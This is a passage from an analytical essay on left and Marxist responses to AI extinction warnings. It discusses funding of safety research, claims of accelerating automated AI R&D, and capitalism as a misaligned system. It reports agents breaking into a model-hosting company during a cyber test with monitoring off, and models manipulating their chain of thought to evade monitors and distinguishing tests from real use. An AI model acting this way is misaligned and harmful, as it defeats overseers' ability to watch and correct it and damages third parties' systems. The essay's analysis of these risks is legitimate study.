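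He also gave up some money by leaving Anthropic after four months, since employees have to stay six before they own any of their shares. But he kept his shares in OpenAI. When a Stanford professor asked him about them in November, he agreed that they were "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that a few days later he committed to donating their full value to AI safety organisations.

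### The alarm as a pretext

In the World Socialist Web Site's *Behind the “A.I. Catastrophe” stampede* (2026), published a week after the resignation, Andre Damon says that the dangers of powerful AI in the hands of profit-seeking companies "are real". But he thinks the press and politicians turned a genuine warning into an emergency that serves to push through measures the companies and the state had already prepared.

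Damon argues that the companies offer to admit outside evaluators, whom they would choose themselves, in the hope of avoiding binding regulation. He says they also want federal law to override state laws, and are moving closer to the national security agencies, which will bring secrecy and legal immunity. He concludes that AI will therefore serve American imperialism and escape democratic control.

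Damon's argument is compatible with Coxon and Hubinger being entirely sincere, because it only has to explain why so many powerful people took up their warning within days. Coxon gave it some support when he told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps Anthropic justify pressing on.

Damon's historical parallels are weaker. One is the Bush administration's warning in 2002 that the smoking gun in Iraq might be a mushroom cloud. Iraq turned out to have no nuclear weapons, whereas Damon believes the dangers of AI are real. The other is the 2020 slogan that the cure for COVID-19 must not be worse than the disease. People used it to play down a danger and remove the protections against it, so it seems closer to the reaction of President Trump, who called the AI warnings a "hoax" and wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose". Rezgar Akrawi quotes both remarks in Links'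 *The silent bomb*.

Trump's reaction is the main difficulty for Damon. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, Trump rejected the idea because the United States might lose its lead over China, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*. If the alarm served to bind AI to the American state, we would expect its president to welcome it. An extinction scare is also a poor way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters tend to want more of it.

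Damon could reply that the president is not the whole state, and that other officials can exploit an alarm the president dismisses. He could also say that weak federal rules would calm voters while displacing stronger state rules. Both replies are plausible. Damon would have good evidence if drafts of the immunity or override provisions existed before September and their sponsors then began to cite Coxon. If the alarm mostly led to binding rules that the companies opposed, he would be wrong.

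### Blaming the machine

In Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI*, John Bellamy Foster instead complains that people credit AI with powers that belong to the companies behind it.

The argument comes from the first volume of *Capital*. A religious fetish is an object that worshippers credit with powers of its own, and Marx thought that markets lead people to treat ordinary goods in a similar way. A weaver and a farmer never meet to settle how much weaving is worth a day of farm work. They see only the prices of cloth and corn, so a relation between their labour looks like a property of the goods.

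Foster adapts this to AI by drawing on Kate Crawford, a scholar at Microsoft Research. Crawford uses the term "enchanted determinism" for the belief that AI is both magical and certain in its results. She calls the hope that AI will solve every problem and the fear that it is the greatest peril "metaphysical twins". Both distract people from asking whom AI systems serve, and both largely leave out the miners in Congo who dig cobalt for a dollar or two a day and the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic images and text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour.

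Foster's best example is Google, where more than three thousand employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone video for the American military. In his account, Google turned their moral objection to the company's conduct into a technical question about whether the technology might kill people "incorrectly", which better AI could fix. AI safety researchers would make the same mistake if they treated alignment as the whole problem, because an aligned system might do what a terrible owner wants.

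Fiction offers some support too. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), and he took it from the Czech word for forced labour. His robots are factory-made workers who rise up and kill nearly everyone. A Marxist can reasonably say that fear of machines has been mixed with fear of workers from the start.

Akrawi concedes much more to AI safety than Foster does. He reports that models have begun to tell tests apart from real use, and he thinks AI systems could slip out of control. But he calls this "just the tip of the iceberg". He worries most that companies use AI to steer the attention of billions of people and gradually weaken their ability to think. He cites research linking frequent use of AI tools to poorer critical thinking, and a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found reduced brain activity in people who relied on AI to write. These are good reasons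 for concern, but they do not show that the effect on thinking is the graver danger, because people can recover from bad habits of thought but not from extinction.

Hubinger's statement fits this kind of explanation quite well. His sentence "AI could kill all humans" leaves out the people who train the system and decide to run it. When he worries about superintelligence "arising from recursive self-improvement", he describes it almost as a natural event.

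Coxon's statement does not fit the view that fear of AI distracts people from its owners. He says that companies are racing, and he called the race a gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he told AFP that it was "really insane" for for-profit companies to build this technology. Marks, who like Coxon is among the people who fear AI most, also mentioned commercial incentives without prompting.

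A deeper problem with the argument is that Marx did not regard fetishism as a simple mistake. Prices really do have power over a weaver who cannot sell his cloth, even though they are only the result of what other people do. Similarly, AI could be the product of underpaid workers and rich owners and still do things that none of them intended. Foster shows that AI has human causes, but it doesn't follow that humans can always control it. He even seems to repeat the fetishism he criticises when he predicts that AI systems will end up consuming themselves by training on their own output, driven partly by "their own inner technological logic".

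Opinion research could provide better evidence. Foster's case would be stronger if fear of AI depended on how insecure people felt at work and not on what they knew about AI. Researchers could also give some people an article about extinction, then ask whether they wanted to tax or regulate AI companies. If the article made them less interested in the companies, that would be evidence of displacement. If it made them angrier at the companies, as Coxon evidently is, Foster would need another explanation.

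### Does doom sell?

Many people who are not Marxists think that warnings of extinction are good for business. According to The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?*, AI companies regularly tell the public that their technology could kill everyone because doing so "excites investors". The reasoning is that software dangerous enough to end the world must also be capable enough to do useful work such as accounting.

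The computer scientist Cal Newport said on PBS that Anthropic's model Mythos was not a revolutionary advance in finding software flaws, and that he thought the company had "turned up the rhetoric" about danger to make the model seem exceptional. GZERO Media says a slower pace would also suit companies struggling to finance and build their data centres.

Another version of the charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation for their own benefit. If the public decides that only a few responsible firms can be trusted with AI, lawmakers may introduce rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Marxists can readily use this version because they expect large companies to use the state to protect their profits.

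Coxon's case is hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings are advertising. If he had wanted to profit from Anthropic's valuation, he could have waited two months and owned some of the company. His OpenAI shares leave a little room for suspicion. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said that a stock-market listing in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of growing concern about safety, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026). Globes acknowledges that OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway, but in either case a delay does not help a shareholder who wants to profit.

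Anthropic went ahead with its own listing, although The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that Hubinger's statement might complicate it. Market estimates before the listing were that the company would raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. In November it raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, still the largest offering ever, and it was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day. Talk of extinction evidently did not scare investors away, but AI shares had been falling that month for other reasons, so these figures cannot show whether the talk raised or lowered the price.

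The blogger Scott Alexander, who has long taken AI risk seriously, replies to all of these charges in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He says experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. In 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

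I think this is strong evidence against the claim that the companies made up the fear.

The survey is weaker evidence that the fear is correct, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to respond, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting its effects.

Alexander also points out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they founded them. This is evidence that they are sincere, though a sincere belief can become useful to the person who holds it. Finally, he argues that these plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that persuades people its product might kill them gives them a reason to ban it. On the day of Anthropic's listing, protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on models that can build their own successors.

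The best test of whether the warnings are advertising would be to compare what executives say in public with what they say in private. If the warnings are advertising, executives should sound more alarmed in public. Coxon says many of them instead tone down their language for the press and admit their fear in private. Marks says more senior employees are generally more worried. Both men may be mistaken about their colleagues, and internal messages released in a court case would be much better evidence than their accounts.

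### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

If one of these explanations is right, and the people who warn about AI have an interest in doing so, how much should that change anyone's mind about AI?

A reader might start by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is as dangerous as Hubinger says. If company researchers are three times as likely to warn of the danger when it is real as when it isn't, their warnings should raise the reader's estimate to 25 per cent. If they would be equally likely to warn either way, because doing so benefits them, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Exposing their interest is therefore a reason to disregard their warnings, but not to go below 10 per cent. Moving the estimate in either direction would then take evidence about AI itself, just as Marx needed arithmetic to refute Senior.

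The central argument is also much older than the companies. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's worry is recognisably the same as Hubinger's, and he had no AI company to promote. Ball therefore can't be right about where the story of AI doom began when he describes it, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, as imposed by the industry itself.

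A Marxist can answer that Good also lived under capitalism, and that we still need to explain why his idea spread. Few people paid attention to it for decades, and it reached the front pages when the companies were worth more than a trillion dollars. This is a fair point, but AI also became much more capable over the same period, which seems a simpler reason for more people to worry about it.

Fears about AI also have social explanations that don't involve class. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* traces today's imagined catastrophes to nuclear weapons, which it calls the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. People who grew up with missiles less than 40 minutes away may have learned to expect the same of later inventions. Anyone who prefers a class explanation has to show that it accounts for something this one doesn't.

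People with very different politics from Damon's also infer a campaign's purpose from who stands to gain. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, suggested that Coxon's resignation was part of a coordinated effort. A partisan newsletter, amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, defends Sacks by noting that the Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that advocates of AI regulation were among the first to share his thread. It admits that no document shows a donor directing any of this. Briefing a newspaper in advance is ordinary, and mostly shows that Coxon wanted people to notice. Damon thinks the campaign is meant to prevent binding regulation, while the newsletter suspects it is meant to promote it, and they can't both be right.

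Some people also profit from dismissing the danger, so if a financial interest is a reason to distrust warnings about AI, it is an equally good reason to distrust reassurances. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections and campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised it $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), though he has reportedly since withdrawn his support.

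### Who works in AI safety, and who pays for it?

Funding supports a class explanation better than claims about hidden motives do. Hubinger and Marks, who study how to control advanced AI, work for a company that sells it. Outside the companies, the field depends heavily on a few people who made their fortunes in technology. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among those who pay for research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.

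Some of this money comes from people with a stake in AI companies. As amuse on X notes, Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In 2025, a fund associated with Tallinn recommended more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, whose leader was among the first to share Coxon's thread.

AI safety groups' financial connection to AI companies is likely to grow. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant, and that a further $40 billion a year in giving depends on two stock-market listings. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per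 cent of theirs. At the first day's share price, the company's pledge alone would be worth about $65 billion. If AI safety groups receive even a small part of this money, their budgets will depend on the share price of a company they are supposed to scrutinise.

This doesn't mean the researchers are lying. A donor doesn't need to tell researchers what to conclude if he can choose people who already ask the questions he finds interesting. A Marxist would therefore expect the field to study tests, standards and technical controls, and to spend little time on whether private companies should own frontier AI. One could check this by comparing the proposals of groups that depend on AI fortunes with those of academics and trade unions that don't. The survey that Alexander cites suggests that independent researchers are worried too, but he doesn't report what they think about ownership.

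Less is known about the field's politics. Many of its members came to it through effective altruism, a movement that studies how people can do the most good with their money and careers. In surveys of that movement, a large majority of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left. But those surveys cover effective altruists in general, and many people on the centre-left are content with private ownership.

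Schneier on Security criticises the movement's philosophy instead of its funding. It warns that a dogmatic longtermist, someone who gives overriding weight to the far future, would sacrifice people alive today to prevent a prophesied extinction. This may be true of some longtermists, but Hubinger is talking about the next decade, and most of the people who would die are already alive.

It is also unclear which class the companies' safety researchers belong to. They work for a wage, as Marx's workers do, but their shares make them part-owners of the business. A slowdown might protect their jobs from automation but reduce the value of their shares. Coxon has tried to resolve this conflict by leaving the industry and promising his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations, though the amount they receive will still depend on how well OpenAI does.

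## Do Marxists think AI could escape human control?

Hubinger fears that AI systems will improve themselves until nobody can control them. Marxists disagree among themselves about whether AI could escape control at all. Akrawi thinks it could, others think the technology isn't capable of it, and a few think the left has badly underestimated the technology.

Marx's theory doesn't settle whether AI can think. Materialists believe that thought is something matter does, so they have no obvious reason to reserve it for brains. But Marxists also hold that human thinking grows out of social life and practical work, which a language model has never taken part in. In *The German Ideology*, Marx and Engels write that "language is practical consciousness", which could support the view that a language model can think. In the same passage, they say that language arises only from people's need to deal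 with one another, which could support the opposite view, since a model has no such need.

### Could AI build its own successor?

Wittekindt (2026) makes the most direct case against the idea that AI could escape human control in *Is AI going to kill us all?*, written for the Revolutionary Communist International, a Trotskyist organisation. He points out that the usual stories of extinction, such as an engineered virus or a nuclear war that AI tricks people into starting, require far more sophisticated AI than exists today. Recursive self-improvement is supposed to produce that AI, but Wittekindt says this "remains an impossibility" with today's technology.

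He says that bottlenecks strictly cap the pace of progress, and his account of how models improve suggests that cost and data are two of them. In the late 2010s, researchers found that models get steadily better if developers increase their size and training data exponentially. The surest way to reach the next level of ability was to use ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much data and computing power, so each step costs much more than the last. New data is also hard to find, because companies have already tried to train on all the human writing they could get.

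Wittekindt's deeper objection is that people who expect an intelligence explosion misunderstand what these models are. The models' abilities come from having ingested "the collective knowledge of humanity". Like other Marxists, Wittekindt complains that companies have appropriated what everyone made. But he also seems to think that relying on human knowledge limits what a model can do, presumably because a machine that got everything from people can't pull far ahead of them.

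A cap on the pace of improvement doesn't make improvement impossible, which weakens the argument about bottlenecks. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new model, and each new model doubles the speed of its research. If every model takes the same amount of work, the next one arrives after 6 months and the one after that after 3, and the total stays under two years no matter how many follow. If each model takes twice as much work as the last, a new one arrives every 12 months. If each takes three times as much work, the gaps grow to 18 months and then 27. Wittekindt's bottlenecks make the slower cases more likely, but only measurement can show how much harder each model is to build than the last.

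Wittekindt's account of scaling also leaves out a source of recent progress, which Eryk Salvaggio, himself sceptical about self-improvement, describes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Developers give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, then train it to produce more of the kind of text that led to correct answers. The model can learn from these checks without more human writing. Wittekindt could reply that such training only brings out abilities the model had already picked up from human writing. This may be partly true of language models, but it isn't true of machine learning in general. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and beat a leading chess program.

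Coxon agrees with Wittekindt about "today's" models. He told interviewers that current models pose no risk of extinction, and that the worst they could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. The two disagree about whether the same methods will soon produce much better models.

### Is a language model just autocomplete?

Morley's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published on the same website three years earlier, challenged a different claim, that AI was already conscious or superhuman. It opens with paragraphs arguing on materialist grounds that AI is unlikely to become conscious. Morley then reveals that ChatGPT wrote them in his style in under ten seconds. He concedes that the writing is convincing, but compares the technologists who expect superintelligence to sects awaiting the second coming of Christ. He thinks the machine does enslave people, but through capitalism.

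By 2026 the technology had advanced enough that Wittekindt had to argue about whether AI could take over AI research. Consciousness was never a very good test of whether AI could escape human control, because a system can do what its operators have forbidden without feeling anything.

In September 2026, Socialist Alternative, an American Trotskyist organisation, still started from the question of whether AI is conscious. Its article *Beyond the Hype* (Costello, 2026) opens with the biologist Richard Dawkins, who spent three days talking to Claude, nicknamed it "Claudia" and decided it was conscious. Costello finds the confusion understandable but blames the companies for giving their products a mystique. He calls "artificial intelligence" a clever marketing term for programs that take in huge amounts of data and adjust themselves to get better at prediction. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is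 an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour makes the related charge that warnings of extinction are a way of selling AI.

Costello is right about the basic training method, but we can infer little from it about what a good predictor can do. A program that has to predict what comes after "4,817 × 2,963 =" may not have been trained on that calculation. If it reliably gets such calculations right, it has in some sense learned to multiply.

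Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* gives the reply from people who take AI risk seriously. It quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and finds much the same view in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and *n+1*. It argues that a system trained to predict across millions of different cases probably has to form some representation of the world. It also disputes whether "predicts the next word" still describes AI models, since developers now train them to give answers that people prefer and to work through problems step by step.

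The article then compares the left's view to climate denial. Carbon dioxide makes up 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter if one doesn't know how its molecules absorb infrared radiation. In both cases, people take a description that makes a mechanism sound trivial as proof that its effects are small.

This is a fair criticism of the reasoning but less fair as a verdict on the left, because climate deniers rejected a broad scientific consensus and there is no comparable consensus that language models will become generally intelligent. Transformer also overreaches when it says the autocomplete view can't account for the trillions that investors have put into AI, because investors can be wrong, and Roberts thinks they are.

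Nicolas Villarreal, a Marxist, goes further than Transformer. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, published in the magazine Cosmonaut, Villarreal (2026) argues that language is thinking and that intelligence is the ability to learn and use linguistic signs. On this view, language models already have some intelligence because they learn and use signs, and the technology leads directly to artificial general intelligence, meaning machines at least as capable as people across all tasks.

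Villarreal's analysis begins from structural Marxism, a school associated with the French philosopher Louis Althusser. Structuralists held that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words more than from a link to objects in the world. On that view, a machine trained only on text can still have access to meaning, because the text contains those relations. Villarreal is therefore impatient with critics who accept only part of this view. Leif Weatherby, in his book *Language Machines*, grants that models genuinely use language but won't call it intelligence. Weatherby coined the term "remainder humanism" for defining the human as whatever machines can't yet do, and Villarreal thinks Weatherby does this too.

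The premise that language is thinking is probably too strong, since some people who lose almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess. But Villarreal's argument may not need that premise. If enough human thought leaves traces in writing, a model could learn to do much of what thinking does, whatever thinking consists of in people. He would then have to show that developers can supply what writing leaves out. In 2023 he expected general machines to need new ways of learning automatically, as well as dexterous robots, and guessed that such machines could emerge by 2040.

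He stands by that date and expects such machines to open a new phase of class struggle. His estimate is cautious by the industry's standards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its successor without human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. Both men could be right, because AI might be able to design better AI long before robots can do manual work such as repairing a boiler.

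Villarreal's main example of left-wing denial is an autumn 2025 editorial in *n+1* subtitled "It's Ok to be a Luddite". The editors called AI, not the human mind, "the weak, narrow, crude machine". They thought its improvement was already slowing and predicted that it would stall. Villarreal finds this as incurious as the mainstream opinion pieces the editors were mocking.

### The record in mathematics and AI research

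The prediction that AI progress would stall has held up badly. AI has helped to settle a mathematics problem that had gone unsolved for 87 years, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions. Villarreal admits that such results have largely come from applying known techniques where nobody had tried them, but he rightly adds that machines could not do this a year earlier.

A larger result may have followed. In late November the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so readers don't have to take its validity on trust. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is really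 the Riemann hypothesis, and the report doesn't establish how much of the work Claude did. But if the proof holds, recombining human knowledge can achieve much more than the editors of *n+1* supposed.

The evidence on AI research has also changed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains a threshold that Anthropic has set for itself. The company crosses it when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. It invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to investigate.

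METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of research, makes the August finding look out of date. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on the company's own index of test scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The acceleration therefore began at about the time *n+1* announced a slowdown.

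METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times its old level without AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also said that models from July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic already has.

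*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. Employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

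Outsiders also can't check much of it. The same blogger, thezvi, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration shows up clearly only when one includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Wittekindt, writing in September, could not have seen those results. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing it would give others a roadmap for going faster. The reason is sensible, but a Marxist can fairly object that a private company owns the best evidence about whether its machines will soon improve themselves, and decides how much of it the public sees.

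Faster research with people in charge is not recursive self-improvement. McCandlish stressed METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer that suggests why. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they did not use feedback well or recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again. The study covered only two cases, and the agents ran on models older than the best ones METR examined. It is still better evidence about open-ended research than any score on tasks with a known answer.

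Salvaggio thinks this problem could get worse in a closed loop. Agents that run on the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, and he compares the result to the howl from a microphone too close to its speaker. METR saw no major bottleneck to progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this. These findings make Wittekindt's "impossibility" hard to maintain, but they cover one year, and nobody can tell from one doubling whether the next will come sooner or later.

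### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Villarreal concedes that AI agents have managed such breaches by combining familiar kinds of weakness, without inventing new techniques. He concedes the same about mathematics, but originality matters much less for safety, because an attack can do harm without it.

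Models could become dangerous even if they only recombine human knowledge. That knowledge includes how to break into computers and how to make people ill. A model can combine pieces of it that no single person has, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Wittekindt's observation that models contain humanity's collective knowledge is, if anything, a reason to expect them to be powerful. Marx thought that factory machines embodied society's general knowledge, but he never concluded that they were harmless to the workers who operated them.

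A writer can consistently deny that AI thinks and still be alarmed by what it does. In TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, the columnist says that AI has no mind and cannot reason or decide anything. He describes the AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face as a simulation of thought meeting very poor security, yet calls it "extremely bad". His position does undercut his assurance that AI can't decide to wipe out humanity, because the agents got in whether or not they decided to in his sense.

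Other sceptics blame the company. Kaufman reports in *A doutrina do choque da IA* (2026) that OpenAI said protective mechanisms were off during the test and nobody had enabled real-time monitoring for out-of-control agents. She also reports that the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan ask whether missing safeguards, rather than an explosion in AI's abilities, explain the attack. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws the opposite lesson in Exame's *Superinteligência fora de controle pode ser mais perigosa que arma nuclear* (2026). He says he used to have to argue in theory that AI could do serious harm without anyone designing it to, and that the July incident and others like it have changed this.

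These explanations are compatible. OpenAI was careless, and its carelessness mattered because the agents were capable of a serious attack. Nobody had to monitor the chatbots of 2023 for computer break-ins. Salvaggio's doubts provide little reassurance here either, since breaking into a computer has a clear test of success, and models learn that kind of task best.

The break-in was still far from a permanent loss of control. That would require AI systems to keep running while people tried hard to shut them down, which would probably take much better models. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, says some people doubt AI can make the conceptual leaps that self-improvement may require. Others think today's systems already have enough human ideas to work with and can quickly build and test designs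 unlike their own. If they are right, a model could produce a better successor without having an original idea.

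## How have AI safety researchers answered the charge that capitalism is the real misaligned system?

Some people on the left answer the fear of a powerful machine that pursues only one goal by saying that the capitalist company is already such a machine. In the older form of this charge, people who fear AI are really describing companies, and the danger from AI itself is imaginary. In the newer form, the danger is real and capitalism causes it. AI safety researchers have answered the older form at length, but much of what they say doesn't address the newer one.

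### Ted Chiang's strawberry picker

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known version of the older charge in an essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). Elon Musk had described a strawberry-picking AI that redesigns itself to pick more strawberries and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this sounded like a technology startup, which tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for instance, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the repayments from their earnings.

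According to Chiang, the strawberry picker lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He used to find it odd that these imaginary AIs could solve problems no human could, yet never asked that question. Then he noticed that companies don't ask it either. The people who run them are capable of insight, but under capitalism they aren't rewarded for using it and are expected to let the market decide what is good. He concludes that when billionaires imagine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, they imagine something that behaves as they do, "a devil in their own image".

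Chiang considers whether technology companies spread the fear of AI to distract people from how the companies use personal data, but he points out that Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had good reason to want such a distraction, was complacent about AI. He concludes that the fear is probably genuine and that it reveals more about the people who have it than about AI.

He asks companies "not to abandon capitalism completely" but to rethink how they practise it, which isn't a Marxist conclusion. Marx would have expected little from this, because a thoughtful owner still has the same competitors. The comparison between companies and AI didn't come from Marxists either. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small, but argued that people already share the world with artificial agents in the form of corporations. The comparison also appeared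 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. *The UFAI among us* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") describes an imaginary AI that uses people as its components, then says that its readers probably already belong to one.

### From a chief scientist's post to the profit motive

Nick Couldry, a media sociologist, makes the newer charge in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). He says fears of extinction "were not hype" and rest on careful argument, citing *An Alien Mind* (2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as an example. Two months earlier, Seymour had written in the same magazine that extinction warnings were a sales pitch.

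Pachocki worries about recursive self-improvement and about OpenAI's ability to check what its current models are doing. A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. OpenAI tries not to grade the thoughts themselves, because rewarding a model for acceptable thoughts could teach it to hide the others. Pachocki reports that the company can rely less and less on reading the chain of thought.

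Couldry argues that in any sensible world this would be enough to stop development. Yet Pachocki proposes only to pace self-improvement because, as Couldry quotes him, it is "the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Couldry takes remaining at the frontier to mean staying economically competitive. He concludes that Pachocki's reasoning is a symptom of an underlying problem, capitalism, under which companies develop very powerful computers almost exclusively for economic ends.

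Pachocki's post supports the first half of this better than the second. His actual phrase is "the frontier of AI research", and he immediately adds that he doesn't think researchers should collectively accelerate research greatly. He never mentions profit. The strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. He also says that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns and for safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Couldry is right that this falls short of a halt, but he gives Pachocki too little credit for it.

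Couldry also says that models are getting better at hiding what they do. Pachocki gives three reasons why monitoring is failing, and only the first is much like hiding: models are becoming better at manipulating their own reasoning, they can now do more without writing their thoughts down, and their reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to grade.

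A chief scientist might leave profit out of a public post even if it mattered a great deal, and Couldry could have made his inference from other parts of the post. Pachocki says that progress comes mainly from computing power, and that OpenAI sought much more of it than planned because this seemed the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the outcome. Somebody has to pay for the computers, and investors want a return. Pachocki could care only about safety and still depend on a business that has to make money, which is the kind of pressure Marx meant when he said that the antagonism wasn't between individuals. Pachocki also gives a commercial motive in a footnote. He says OpenAI hid the reasoning of an early model partly to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another company's output, though he says monitoring was the more important reason.

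Competition and profit are still different things. Couldry lists "national economic competition" and "abstract efficiency" alongside corporate profit, and a state laboratory could pursue the first two. He also mentions that OpenAI withdrew its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model three weeks after the post. The withdrawal counts against the view that profit is the only motive, although a company can also lose money by releasing a product that misbehaves.

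Couldry's inference doesn't require surplus value or the theory of fettering, and writing for a socialist magazine doesn't make him a Marxist. His book *Predatory AI* (2026) is mainly about corporations capturing people's mental lives. A commentator on LessWrong read the same post by Pachocki differently. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* summarizes the post as saying that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, and that the solution involves voluntary slowdowns, coordination and more work on alignment. The summary doesn't mention ownership.

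### Does the resemblance make the danger unreal?

Scott Alexander answered Chiang within a month, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts that capitalism resembles a misaligned superintelligence. Evolution relentlessly favours reproductive fitness, capitalism does the same for money, and a superintelligence might pursue its own goal in the same way. The people who make up Facebook know that users value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. In Alexander's view, a superintelligence could likewise understand what people value and not care.

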